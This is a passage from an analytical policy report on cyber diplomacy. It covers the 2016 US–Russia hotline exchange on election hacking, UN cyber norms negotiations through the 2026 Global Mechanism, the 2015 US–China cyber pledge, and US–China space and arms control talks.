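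The committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side. Only three had any substance. After the initial message, the United States sent further technical information. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had suffered some of the same attacks. The other five messages were probably acknowledgements and other formalities.

*Moscow says replied to Washington query on US vote hacking* (Çelik, 2017) reports Krutskikh as saying that Moscow sent a preliminary response the day after the first message and a detailed one in January, before Donald Trump's inauguration. In *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (The Moscow Times, 2017), Oleg Khramov, then a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, complained that the first American message was "vaguely-worded" and that it repeated press reports. He said that a second message,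 with specific internet addresses, came only in early 2017, and that Washington never followed up on Moscow's "exhaustive answers".

If Khramov's date is right, the useful technical data arrived after the election and after 29 December, when the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian officials and sanctioned the FSB and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. By then Moscow had little reason to think its answer would change anyone's mind.

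### Why Washington wrote when it had already spoken

Rice told the Senate committee that Russian officials often complained that Washington was not using the standard official channels. She saw the hotline as a way to answer this complaint without escalating. In the administration's view, Obama had delivered the message himself in September.

Tobias Nanz, a German researcher who has studied the "red phone", told VOA that in diplomacy the medium can matter more than the message, and that the choice of this link underlined how serious Obama was. The blog Electrospaces suggests a more practical reason, that governments prefer to write when every word counts. That ruled out the secure telephone lines between foreign and defence ministries, and the leaders' hotline probably seemed too dramatic. The blog also argues that the link should not have been used for a political warning, because it was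 meant for technical information about incidents that could be mistaken for an attack.

Rice's explanation is more convincing, because a government that wanted to escalate in late October had stronger options ready. Her reasoning also answers the complaint of an intelligence official, who told NBC that the message was "muddled" and drew no clear line. The message was vaguer than the letter of 7 October, but that letter had already described the consequences. Putin replied to the letter through his ambassador about a week later. Rice called the reply "denial and obfuscation", and its only notable point was a reminder that Russia was still a nuclear power.

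The exchange was also of some use to Moscow. Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US* reports that in December 2018 Nikolai Murashov, a deputy head of the incident centre that had prepared the Russian answer, offered to publish the whole correspondence if Washington agreed. He presented the replies as proof of cooperation. The Americans had used the official channel so that Russia could not complain about procedure, but this also allowed Russia to point out that it had answered through that channel.

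### Did the warnings restrain Russia?

Several American officials thought that US warnings had restrained Russia, though none of them specifically credited the message of 31 October. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in mid-November that Russian activity "seemed to have curtailed" since the public accusation of 7 October. Avril Haines, the deputy national security adviser, credited Obama's conversation with Putin in September with stopping Russia from manipulating the vote itself. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, believed that Russia could have done more and had decided not to. This suggested to her that American deterrence had had some effect, though she said nobody could be completely sure.

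James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had been rapporteur of the UN cyber group in 2010, told The New York Times that it was a little bold to claim success. The Russians had mostly finished their hacking, he said, so there was not much left to deter.

Later evidence counts at least partly against the officials. The Senate committee found that Russian hackers remained active after Obama's September warning. In October, GRU officers were still looking for weaknesses on county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida. Days before the election, they sent election officials and organisations in Florida more than 100 e-mails that carried malware and were disguised as messages from an election equipment supplier. These e-mails went out around the time of the NRRC message or shortly after it. The committee concluded that the high-level warnings "may or may not have tempered"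 what Moscow did.

Russia may still have held back from something worse, as Haines believed. But the vote count may also have gone unaltered because Moscow never planned to change it or found it too hard. In their 7 October statement, American officials had judged that changing results by hacking would be extremely difficult.

A separate effect of the NRRC message is even harder to find. Putin had heard the complaint from Obama eight weeks earlier, Brennan had made it before that, and the administration had published part of it. The message of 31 October added a formal record and, eventually, some technical data. A change in Russian behaviour in the last eight days of the campaign could have resulted from any of the earlier warnings.

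### Deliberate acts and a link for misunderstandings

Rose Gottemoeller was a senior State Department arms control official when the cyber measures began, so she is not a neutral judge of the NRRCs. But she and Zhukov acknowledge that the centres exist to prevent accidental conflict and were never designed to manage deliberate threats. This matters a lot for cyber incidents, because the question in most of them is whether the other government acted deliberately.

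The 2001 message worked well partly because both sides wanted Moscow to understand the American alert correctly, and because Moscow could check the explanation against television news. The joint Y2K watch in Colorado had also depended on both sides wanting to avoid a false alarm.

An accusation of hacking is different because the recipient may have something to hide. Suppose American officials think it 80 percent likely that Moscow ordered an intrusion, and Moscow denies it when asked. Moscow would deny it whether or not it was guilty, so the officials should still think it 80 percent likely. To change their estimate, Moscow would have to do something a guilty government would be reluctant to do, such as hand over the records of the server involved or arrest the hackers.

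The Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC), which ran Moscow's end of the hotline, is part of the Ministry of Defence. So is the GRU, 12 of whose officers American prosecutors charged in 2018 over the 2016 election hacking. Russia's answer to the US message in 2016 came from the FSB, whose chief had already denied the accusations to CIA Director John Brennan that August. The hotline itself worked as the two presidents had designed it.

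Sending evidence to a suspected government can also help it hide better next time. Sean Kanuck, a former American intelligence officer for cyber issues, told CyberScoop that when a government publicly names a culprit, it also tells that culprit that its methods of concealment have failed. The same must be true of a private message with technical details, although an innocent government would need those details to investigate. The sender therefore has a reason to be vague, and Khramov complained that the first message was vague.

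Such a link can still help when an attack is deliberate. It can alert leaders to something their own agencies or criminals on their territory have done without permission. A government can also use it to back down quietly, by denying everything and calling off its hackers. A denial on the NRRC link is therefore poor evidence that a warning has failed, though the GRU's e-mails to Florida are better evidence that this one did. If the victim decides to retaliate, it can use the link to explain the limits of its response, much as Armitage explained the alert in 2001. That would keep a misunderstanding from making the attack more dangerous, even if the link did nothing to prevent it.

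Governments have rarely used the link for cyber matters. According to figures the American centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov, it sent and received 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022. The total includes messages to and from other members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, so the number exchanged with Russia may be much smaller. Washington and Moscow opened another cyber channel in 2021, which may partly explain the low total. By comparison, the two countries exchanged more than 2,000 notifications under New START in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in February 2023, and most of its notifications stopped, but the two centres kept testing the line every two hours.

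## The UN cyber groups from agreed norms to a permanent forum, 2013–2026

In June 2013, the same month Obama and Putin announced their cyber links, a UN group of experts from fifteen countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). Neither this group nor its successors wrote a binding rule. Later groups added eleven voluntary norms, but the talks broke down in 2017 and then split between two competing bodies. A permanent forum later replaced these groups and held its first full session in July 2026.

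| Years | Body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Cyber Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) | 15 | Report accepting that international law applies |
| 2014–2015 | Cyber GGE | 20 | Report with eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Cyber GGE | 25 | No report |
| 2019–2021 | Cyber GGE | 25 | Report with advice on carrying out the norms |
| 2019–2021 | Cyber open-ended working group (OEWG) | All UN members | Report endorsing the earlier results |
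| 2021–2025 | Cyber OEWG | All UN members | Contact directory and plan for a permanent forum |
| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All UN members | Agenda for 2026 and 2027 so far |

### International law in 2013, eleven norms in 2015

In the main sentence of their 2013 report, the experts wrote that "International law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable" (quoted in Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized*, 2017). Washington had argued since 2004 that existing law was enough, and Russia and China now agreed, at least in principle, that it applied. The experts also wrote that state sovereignty applies to ICT activities. That suited Moscow and Beijing, which cite sovereignty to justify controlling what their citizens read online. But the experts left open how the law applied. For example, the Charter forbids the use of force, but they did not say whether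 wiping a bank's records would count.

The next group finished its report on 26 June 2015. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015) lists eleven norms, most of them about cooperating with other states or securing one's own networks. States should protect their critical infrastructure, report software flaws responsibly, secure their supply chains, help one another against criminals and respect human rights online. After an incident, they should consider all the relevant information, including how hard it is to identify the attacker.

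Only three of the eleven norms are mainly about what a government should not do. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts. It should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. It should not harm another country's computer emergency response teams or use its own teams for attacks. *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts the norms on infrastructure and response teams as American successes.

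The norm against harming cyber emergency response teams resembles the old promise not to interfere with satellites that verified missile treaties. Each side depends on its own teams to work out what has happened to its networks, and gains little from stopping the other side's teams from doing the same.

### What the infrastructure norm leaves out

The critical infrastructure norm is the most relevant of the eleven to strategic stability, and its wording is narrow. Under it, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that break their obligations under international law and either deliberately damage critical infrastructure or hinder its use "to provide services to the public".

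Each of these phrases excludes some conduct from the norm. Copying a power company's files does no damage, and neither does malware placed in its control room for later use. If a virus spreads beyond its target and accidentally shuts down a hospital, the damage may not count as intentional. In a war, an army may sometimes lawfully attack a power station that supplies enemy forces, and the norm would then not apply. Commentators often summarise the norm as a peacetime rule, and although the text does not mention peace, its reference to international law has much the same effect. The experts also wrote that norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law allows.

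The norm therefore depends on the question the experts had left open. Governments that disagree about which cyber operations are unlawful will also disagree about which ones the norm covers.

Nuclear command and warning systems do not appear in the list. The experts invited each government to say which infrastructure it considered critical, so a nuclear power could in principle name its launch network, though such a network hardly provides a service to the public and few governments would want to draw attention to it. Johnson had suggested in 1999 that states promise not to attack each other's strategic command and warning systems. The 2015 group had enough nuclear powers to discuss this idea, since seven of its twenty members had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not admit to having them.

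The norm could still help nuclear stability indirectly. Military bases draw power from civilian grids and send some of their traffic over civilian telephone networks, so a state that left those grids and networks alone would also avoid some dangerous mistakes.

### Why the 2017 group failed

The General Assembly asked the next group, with 25 members, to study how international law applied. On 23 June 2017, the last day of its fourth session, the group ended its work without agreeing on a report. Members disagreed mainly over paragraph 34 of the draft, which dealt with three bodies of law.

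Self-defence is the right under Article 51 of the UN Charter to respond to an armed attack with force. If a cyber operation caused two airliners to collide and hundreds of people died, the victim state could argue that it had suffered such an attack. Its response would not have to be a cyber operation.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that is lawful when it responds to another state's unlawful act and aims to make that state stop. If the shutdown only delayed flights for an afternoon, the victim might break into the server the hackers were using and disable it.

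International humanitarian law limits how armies fight during a war, whoever started it. For example, it would forbid either side from shutting down a civilian hospital's life-support machines.

In 2015 the experts avoided naming either self-defence or humanitarian law. They noted the "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law", which could be read as including self-defence. They also listed four principles from humanitarian law: humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (telling soldiers from civilians). In 2017 the American expert, Michele Markoff, asked for clear statements instead.

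Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group of Governmental Experts*, argued that states would be safer if they knew in advance how others might and might not respond to a cyber incident. She said a report that covered only the peaceful settlement of disputes would neither deter attackers nor make clear to other countries that a victim's response had legal limits. She concluded that those who refused to affirm the law believed they were free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints".

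The Cuban expert, Rodríguez (2017), objected in *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* that the same paragraph would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations" and justify sanctions, or even military action, by states "claiming to be victims". He said the draft treated malicious use of ICTs as equivalent to an armed attack, and that applying humanitarian law would legitimise war. He wanted negotiations on a binding treaty, which the draft did not mention.

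Russia and China sided with Cuba, although China published no statement of its own, according to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. The Russian diplomat Andrey Krutskikh argued that states needed reliable ways to identify an attacker before anyone approved countermeasures and self-defence. *Back to Square One?*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, notes that he had also called for treating cyber attacks as armed attacks, which would have made self-defence easier to claim.

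Markoff had the better legal case. Humanitarian law does not make a war legitimate, any more than rules on prisoners do. Very few cyber operations would amount to an armed attack, and according to Just Security, governments are unlikely to claim that they all do. The law also discourages states from guessing who was responsible for an operation, because a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law even if its mistake was reasonable.

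But Cuba worried about how powerful states would use the paragraph, and the law only partly addresses that concern. No court would check the evidence before a strike, so the government that claimed to be the victim would also decide who was guilty. The United States could trace attacks and punish the culprits far better than Cuba could, and Cuba had been under American sanctions for more than half a century. Markoff's claim about her opponents' motives also goes too far, since they had accepted in 2013 and 2015 that the UN Charter applied. They probably accepted limits on states in general but did not want to endorse a list of responses they expected Washington to use.

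The group lost far more than one paragraph when it failed. Its German chair, Karsten Geier, described the losses in a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 19th meeting* (2017). The experts had worked out procedures for telling another state about an incident, templates for asking it for information, and ways of grading how serious an incident was. Geier spent weeks after the last session trying to save this material. Most of the experts accepted his terms, but not all.

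A consensus report links issues, because each expert accepts or rejects the whole text. Russia, China and Cuba would probably have accepted the templates if they had been offered separately, but the United States would not sign a report that was unclear on the law.

### Two groups at once, 2018–2021

Rodríguez had ended his statement by asking for a working group open to every UN member. Russia proposed one the following year, and the General Assembly created it in December 2018. The United States and its allies preferred another small group of experts. The Assembly created that too, and many governments voted for both.

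Russia's resolution also restated the agreed norms with changes. In their section on international law, the 2015 experts had written that accusations against states "should be substantiated" (UNIDIR, *GGE Recommendations International Law*, 2019), and that an attack's apparent origin in a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Russia moved both statements into its list of rules for states. The United States voted against the resolution, partly because it objected to rewriting a text that governments had already agreed.

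The cyber OEWG adopted a report in March 2021 and the cyber GGE adopted one in May, both by consensus. Although the groups had overlapping mandates, they did not produce conflicting sets of rules. The competition between them probably helped. If the Russian-sponsored OEWG had failed while the American-sponsored GGE succeeded, Moscow would have lost its argument for an open format, and Washington faced the same risk in reverse. Every state in the GGE also had a seat in the OEWG, so a government that blocked one report could expect its rivals to block the other.

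The negotiators also attempted less. The United Nations' *OEWG zero draft* (2021), circulated that January, started from the three expert reports governments had already accepted and the eleven existing norms. The final report left out humanitarian law, and the chair moved much of the disputed material into a summary under his own name.

The GGE went further and named humanitarian law, but noted that this law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. This directly answered Cuba's 2017 objection. Cuba was not in the new group, which must have made the wording easier to agree on. The experts also said that states needed to study further how and when the principles apply.

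In the autumn of 2021, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored the annual UN resolution on cybersecurity. By then the General Assembly had approved a second Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), again proposed by Russia, to run until 2025, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) format lapsed.

### The second working group and its directory, 2021–2025

Two months after the second cyber OEWG began its regular sessions, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The group still met eleven times and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer, an adviser to the Swiss-based organisation ICT4Peace, gives much of the credit in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) to the chair, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, who had the group adopt a report every year. Each report added to the agreed text, so members never had to settle everything in the last week.

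The group's most practical result was a directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical expert for other governments to contact about cyber incidents. If a Kenyan bank came under attack from a server in Brazil, officials in Nairobi could look up their Brazilian counterparts and send them a request on a standard form. The UN periodically tests whether the listed contacts respond.

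The 2015 experts had recommended such a directory almost nine years earlier. The directory covers far more countries than the US–Russia link through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but an entry may be a single official rather than a round-the-clock watch. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) still lists making the directory work in a crisis as a task for the coming years.

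The OEWG added no norms. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, members put off a voluntary fund to help poorer countries, and an Iranian proposal on access to technology markets failed for lack of support. Russia and its partners complained at the end that the report focused too much on implementing old norms and too little on developing new ones. Digital Watch also reports that the United States distanced itself from passages on gender and the UN's development goals but did not block the text.

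### The Global Mechanism

Governments had been arguing since 2019 about what should replace the temporary groups. France, with EU support, wanted a "programme of action" that combined plenary meetings with practical working groups. Russia wanted a permanent OEWG, and China later suggested a mixture, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. The General Assembly endorsed a compromise, the Global Mechanism, without a vote on 1 December 2025. It is permanent, open to all UN members and run by consensus, much as Russia wanted. Like the French plan, it also has thematic groups and a mandate to put the existing framework into practice. The mandate calls the framework "cumulative and evolving", which allows for new obligations but doesn't commit states to creating any.

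The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, it holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic group meetings. In the fifth, a review conference decides how the next cycle should run. One of the two thematic groups deals with specific security problems, such as attacks on infrastructure, and the other with helping countries build their defences. Both can discuss issues and make recommendations, but only the plenary can make decisions. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) has scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7–11 December 2026.

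States were slow to agree on procedure, and the organisational session in March 2026 ended without an agenda. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) reports that Russia, with support from Iran, insisted on consensus for every part of the thematic groups' work, including their agendas and choice of experts.

The first full plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, got an agenda adopted on the opening morning, after weeks of consultation. The agenda covers 2026 and 2027, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Delegations still disagreed over appointing officials to lead the thematic groups.

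They also disagreed over letting outsiders attend. Companies, universities and campaign groups can apply to attend the plenary, but a single state can keep an applicant out without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants. López told the plenary that she had consulted the eight governments responsible and that none had changed its mind. The rule matters more for cyber security than for most subjects at the UN, because private companies run many networks and often find intruders first.

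The Conference on Disarmament (CD) is an obvious precedent for a permanent body that works by consensus, and single members have blocked its negotiations for decades. EU Cyber Direct argues that the working groups reached agreement partly because their mandates were about to expire, whereas a permanent forum can always postpone a difficult decision. The Mechanism's two-year agenda gives some protection against deadlock, since CD members have to agree on a new programme of work every year. Its tasks are also mostly modest, so a reluctant state has less to fear from them. But on anything that a major power strongly opposes, the Mechanism will probably do no better than the CD has.

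A binding treaty is the proposal most likely to test the Mechanism. Russian delegates pressed for one in July, along with cyber exercises under UN auspices and improvements to the directory, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that took part in a preparatory meeting. NAIIS wants new obligations to draw on Russia's proposed convention on international information security. The EU wants to implement the eleven norms and work on practical problems such as ransomware, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). Neither side has moved far since Russia's first proposal in 1998, and the Mechanism's rules allow either to block the other's proposals.

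### What states have done since 2015

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by that year's expert report. The same day, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Russia, whose expert had accepted the report's norm on critical infrastructure six months earlier, has denied responsibility.

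In June 2017, four days after the cyber GGE broke up, the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for this attack too. On the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on a network that the Ukrainian armed forces used, which also cut remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. It is harder to say whether this attack broke the infrastructure norm, because armies at war may lawfully attack enemy communications.

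Meyer writes that states have often "honoured in the breach" the norms they agreed. His example is the malware that governments place in one another's power grids, transport controls and water systems. Newspapers reported in 2019 that the United States was planting malware in Russia's power grid. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into infrastructure networks in the United States and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis, an accusation Beijing denied.

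This is good evidence that governments are not acting in the spirit of the norms, but it may not show a breach of the infrastructure norm itself. The wording does not seem to cover malware that has not yet damaged or impaired anything. The norm therefore does not cover the intrusions whose purpose is hardest to judge in a crisis.

Supporters of the norms can point to governments' use of them in protests against cyber attacks. In July 2022 a cyber attack shut down Albanian government services. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations that September. The White House condemned the attack as contrary to the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public, and noted that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical. The EU used similar language about the 2022 satellite attack, and pointed out that Russia had accepted the same expectations as every other UN member.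 Without the 2015 report, the White House and the EU would have had to rely on law whose application to cyber operations was still disputed, or on their own views of good behaviour.

Accused governments have used the report too. Russia regularly answers accusations by demanding evidence, and it can cite the report's sentence saying that accusations should be substantiated. Accusers seldom publish all their evidence, because doing so would help the culprit hide better.

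The protests have not visibly stopped anyone. Hackers attacked Albania again within days of its break with Iran, this time hitting a border control system. On this evidence, the norms have helped governments describe and condemn attacks, and have probably made it easier for allies to condemn them together. There is little sign that the norms have restrained a state with a strong reason to attack, though restraint is hard to observe because states do not announce attacks they decide against.

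States also keep no agreed record of who complies. In 2020 a group of countries including Argentina and South Africa proposed a voluntary survey of how each government was carrying out the 2015 recommendations (DFAT, *Joint OEWG proposal survey of national implementation*, 2020). Meyer's organisation wants to go further and have states review one another's conduct, as they do on human rights in Geneva. The Global Mechanism could set up such reviews, but only if the governments under suspicion agreed.

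## US–China talks on cyber, space and nuclear arms, 2013–2024

The United States and China have never had a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, so they exchange no inspectors or routine notifications. In 2013 the United States and Russia could add computer incidents to a nuclear communications link that their officials already used every day. The United States and China had to build each channel from scratch, and either country could abandon it without endangering a nuclear agreement.

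From 2011, American and Chinese diplomats and officers met in a Strategic Security Dialogue, held alongside their annual economic talks. They could raise cyber, space or nuclear matters there, but the two countries had no nuclear negotiation to which these topics could be added, and Beijing did not want one. Péczeli, in *Strategic Stability and the Future of Arms Control*, writes that China thinks strategic stability talks make sense only between nuclear equals, and that the United States and Russia should keep reducing their arsenals by themselves because they own more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

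### The cyber working group, 2013–2014

Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US–China working group on cyber security in April 2013, during a visit to China. Civilian and military officials held its first meeting in Washington on 8 July. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013), they discussed norms, espionage and the theft of intellectual property, and planned to meet again by the end of the year. The main US complaint was that Chinese hackers were stealing from American companies. According to the National University of Singapore (2017), China demanded that this theft be kept separate from military cyber operations and ordinary spying, and the United States agreed. This also suited the United States, which wanted to stop commercial theft without giving up its own espionage.

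On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with stealing trade information from American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes this as the department's first indictment of state-sponsored hackers. China suspended the working group the same day. A spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the charges fabricated, accused the United States of large-scale cyber theft and surveillance, and said Washington lacked sincerity about solving the problem through dialogue (*China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014).

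Kerry tried to revive the group in Beijing that July but "came home empty-handed" (FCW, *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip*, 2014). In May 2015, Painter told senators that his State Department office was still in touch with Chinese cyber experts (*Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter*, 2015). Washington had also frozen its cyber group with Russia in the spring of 2014, so within a few months the United States had lost its main cyber talks with both China and Russia.

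### What the 2015 pledge covered

In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order that let the US government freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking. By September newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington for a state visit that month, sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate.

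The two presidents announced the result on 25 September. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) states that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The Chinese version, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), has the same wording. This is unusual because the two governments could not agree at the UN on what to call the subject.

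The pledge is a narrow behaviour norm. China would have broken it if army hackers had copied a turbine design and passed it to a state-owned manufacturer, but probably not if they had copied fighter aircraft plans for their own air force. It also did not cover the theft of some 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, discovered that spring, because this was conventional espionage. Malware hidden in a power grid and theft by freelance hackers unknown to their government were also excluded.

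The condition about intent makes a violation hard to prove. The victim can see that someone has copied its files but not who uses them afterwards. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, gives the example of navigation technology, which may be useful to an army, a spy service or a manufacturer.

The two governments also promised timely responses to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review those responses, and a hotline would handle problems with requests. A separate group of senior experts would discuss norms. The ministerial dialogue met three times by the end of 2016 and once more, under a new name, in October 2017, before it lapsed.

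Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place. At the news conference with Xi, he asked, "Are words followed by action?" (Associated Press, *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*, 2015). The pledge required little of Washington, since American officials said they did not steal secrets for companies anyway. China also denied doing so, so it could accept the pledge without admitting anything, and Xi got his state visit without sanctions.

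### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them on American networks. The number fell sharply, to no more than ten a month in 2016, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016). But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The number dipped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought the hackers might have held back to avoid embarrassing him.

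The pledge therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. American pressure fits the dates better, because the United States indicted the five officers in May 2014. If the indictment did frighten Beijing, it did more to reduce theft than the working group, which ended because of it.

Xi's own reforms fit the timing about as well. He was bringing military hacking under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, and officers may have committed some of the earlier theft to earn money on the side. FireEye also credits public exposure of Chinese hacking, including its own 2013 report on the unit in which the five officers served. It had a commercial interest in that explanation, but did not claim exposure was the only cause.

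The Council on Foreign Relations later raised the possibility that Beijing had always meant to continue commercial espionage and only wanted to stop getting caught. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly at its customers, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at avoiding detection. It also counted intrusions of every kind, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage. The fall was probably real, since so many separate groups went quiet, but the figures don't measure how much of it was a fall in commercial theft.

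Some hacking of companies continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The targets included semiconductor firms and an American technology company, where the intruders collected data on navigation software. In several cases FireEye did not see any data leave the network.

American officials began to allege breaches formally in 2018. In a March report quoted by Asia Times, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still using cyber intrusions to take commercial information from American firms. In a November update, the office found that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The office was also making the legal case for tariffs on Chinese goods, so it had an interest in finding breaches.

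Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, gave a more careful account the same month. He told a conference that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year, Bloomberg reported. According to Reuters, he also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Both accounts can be true if hacking fell sharply and then partly recovered. The trade war had begun by then, and the threat of sanctions, which had helped produce the pledge, must have lost some of its force once Washington was imposing tariffs for other reasons as well.

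### Space talks and a link for collision warnings

American law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011, so the State Department led the space talks. The two countries opened a civil dialogue in Beijing in September 2015 on subjects such as debris and collision avoidance. Diplomats held a first exchange on space security in Washington in May 2016. They published almost nothing about it, and the exchange did not become regular.

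The more practical result was a direct link for satellite collision warnings. American officials disclosed it in late 2015, and newspapers called it a space hotline. The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns other countries of possible collisions. Its warnings to China had previously gone through diplomats, which wasted time when a satellite operator might have only a day or two to react.

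The best-documented test of space communications between the two countries went badly. China told the UN in December 2021 that its crewed space station had moved twice that year to avoid satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that it had calculated no significant risk of collision and knew of no Chinese attempt to get in touch. The Chinese Foreign Ministry then said China had sent several e-mails and received no answer. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, but the two governments disagreed about whether China had made contact even though neither had a motive for wanting a collision.

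The situation has improved somewhat since. In 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had, for the first time, warned NASA about a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite.

### One meeting on arms control

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first formal dialogue on arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side. The State Department said afterwards that it had asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risks in several fields, including outer space.

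*China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) suggests that both sides left the talks disappointed. An American official complained of learning nothing new, and the Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US* reports that in January 2024 a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk.

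On 17 July 2024, two months after the two governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, China announced that it would not hold another round of arms control talks for the time being. Its Foreign Ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved or proposed since the November meeting. They were worth a little over $1 billion in total and were mostly for electronics, aircraft parts and drones.

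This was a severe form of issue linkage, because Beijing set a condition for holding any talks at all. Washington was never likely to meet it, since a 1979 US law commits the government to make defensive arms available to Taiwan. A State Department spokesman replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability" and made an arms race more likely.

Taiwan was probably only part of the reason the talks stopped. China had gone eight months without agreeing to a second meeting, and the largest arms package came only in June. Kulacki also points to American tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. He describes an unofficial meeting of nuclear experts in Shanghai in March 2024, after which a longtime Chinese participant in such meetings said he had "lost heart". Space was on the same agenda as nuclear transparency, so discussion of space, where Stewart had hoped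 for progress, stopped too.

### Why Beijing distrusts transparency

Chinese officials have long argued that openness favours the stronger side. Suppose a country has 60 long-range missiles and its opponent has located 50. If the country announces its total, the opponent learns that it has ten left to find. Without that figure, the opponent cannot know whether a first strike would leave two missiles or twenty, and so has more reason not to try one. According to Péczeli, Beijing regards American transparency proposals as a trick to exploit this kind of weakness.

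China also wants Washington to acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Péczeli, who works at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that Beijing takes Washington's refusal as evidence that the United States wants to escape retaliation. Missile defence makes this suspicion worse. At a 2020 discussion described in The Cipher Brief's *The New Battleground for the Arms Race*, Li Bin of Tsinghua University called antisatellite weapons a "byproduct of missile defense", and said that anyone serious about banning them should consider banning missile defence too. The United States' use of a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a satellite in 2008 supports his point, but Washington has refused to trade away missile defence since Reagan's time.

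Some Chinese experts wanted to keep the new subjects out, but Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, told the same audience that any dialogue on strategic stability should include "the new factors, the new technologies".

The best American reply is that China's forces are no longer small. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, up from perhaps 250 a decade earlier, though the United States still had about 3,700. Secrecy may protect a small, steady arsenal, but it encourages an opponent to prepare for the worst when the arsenal is growing fast. Chinese experts at the Shanghai meeting answered that their country sought only a reliable ability to retaliate. They also said it would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, a promise the United States has no way to verify.

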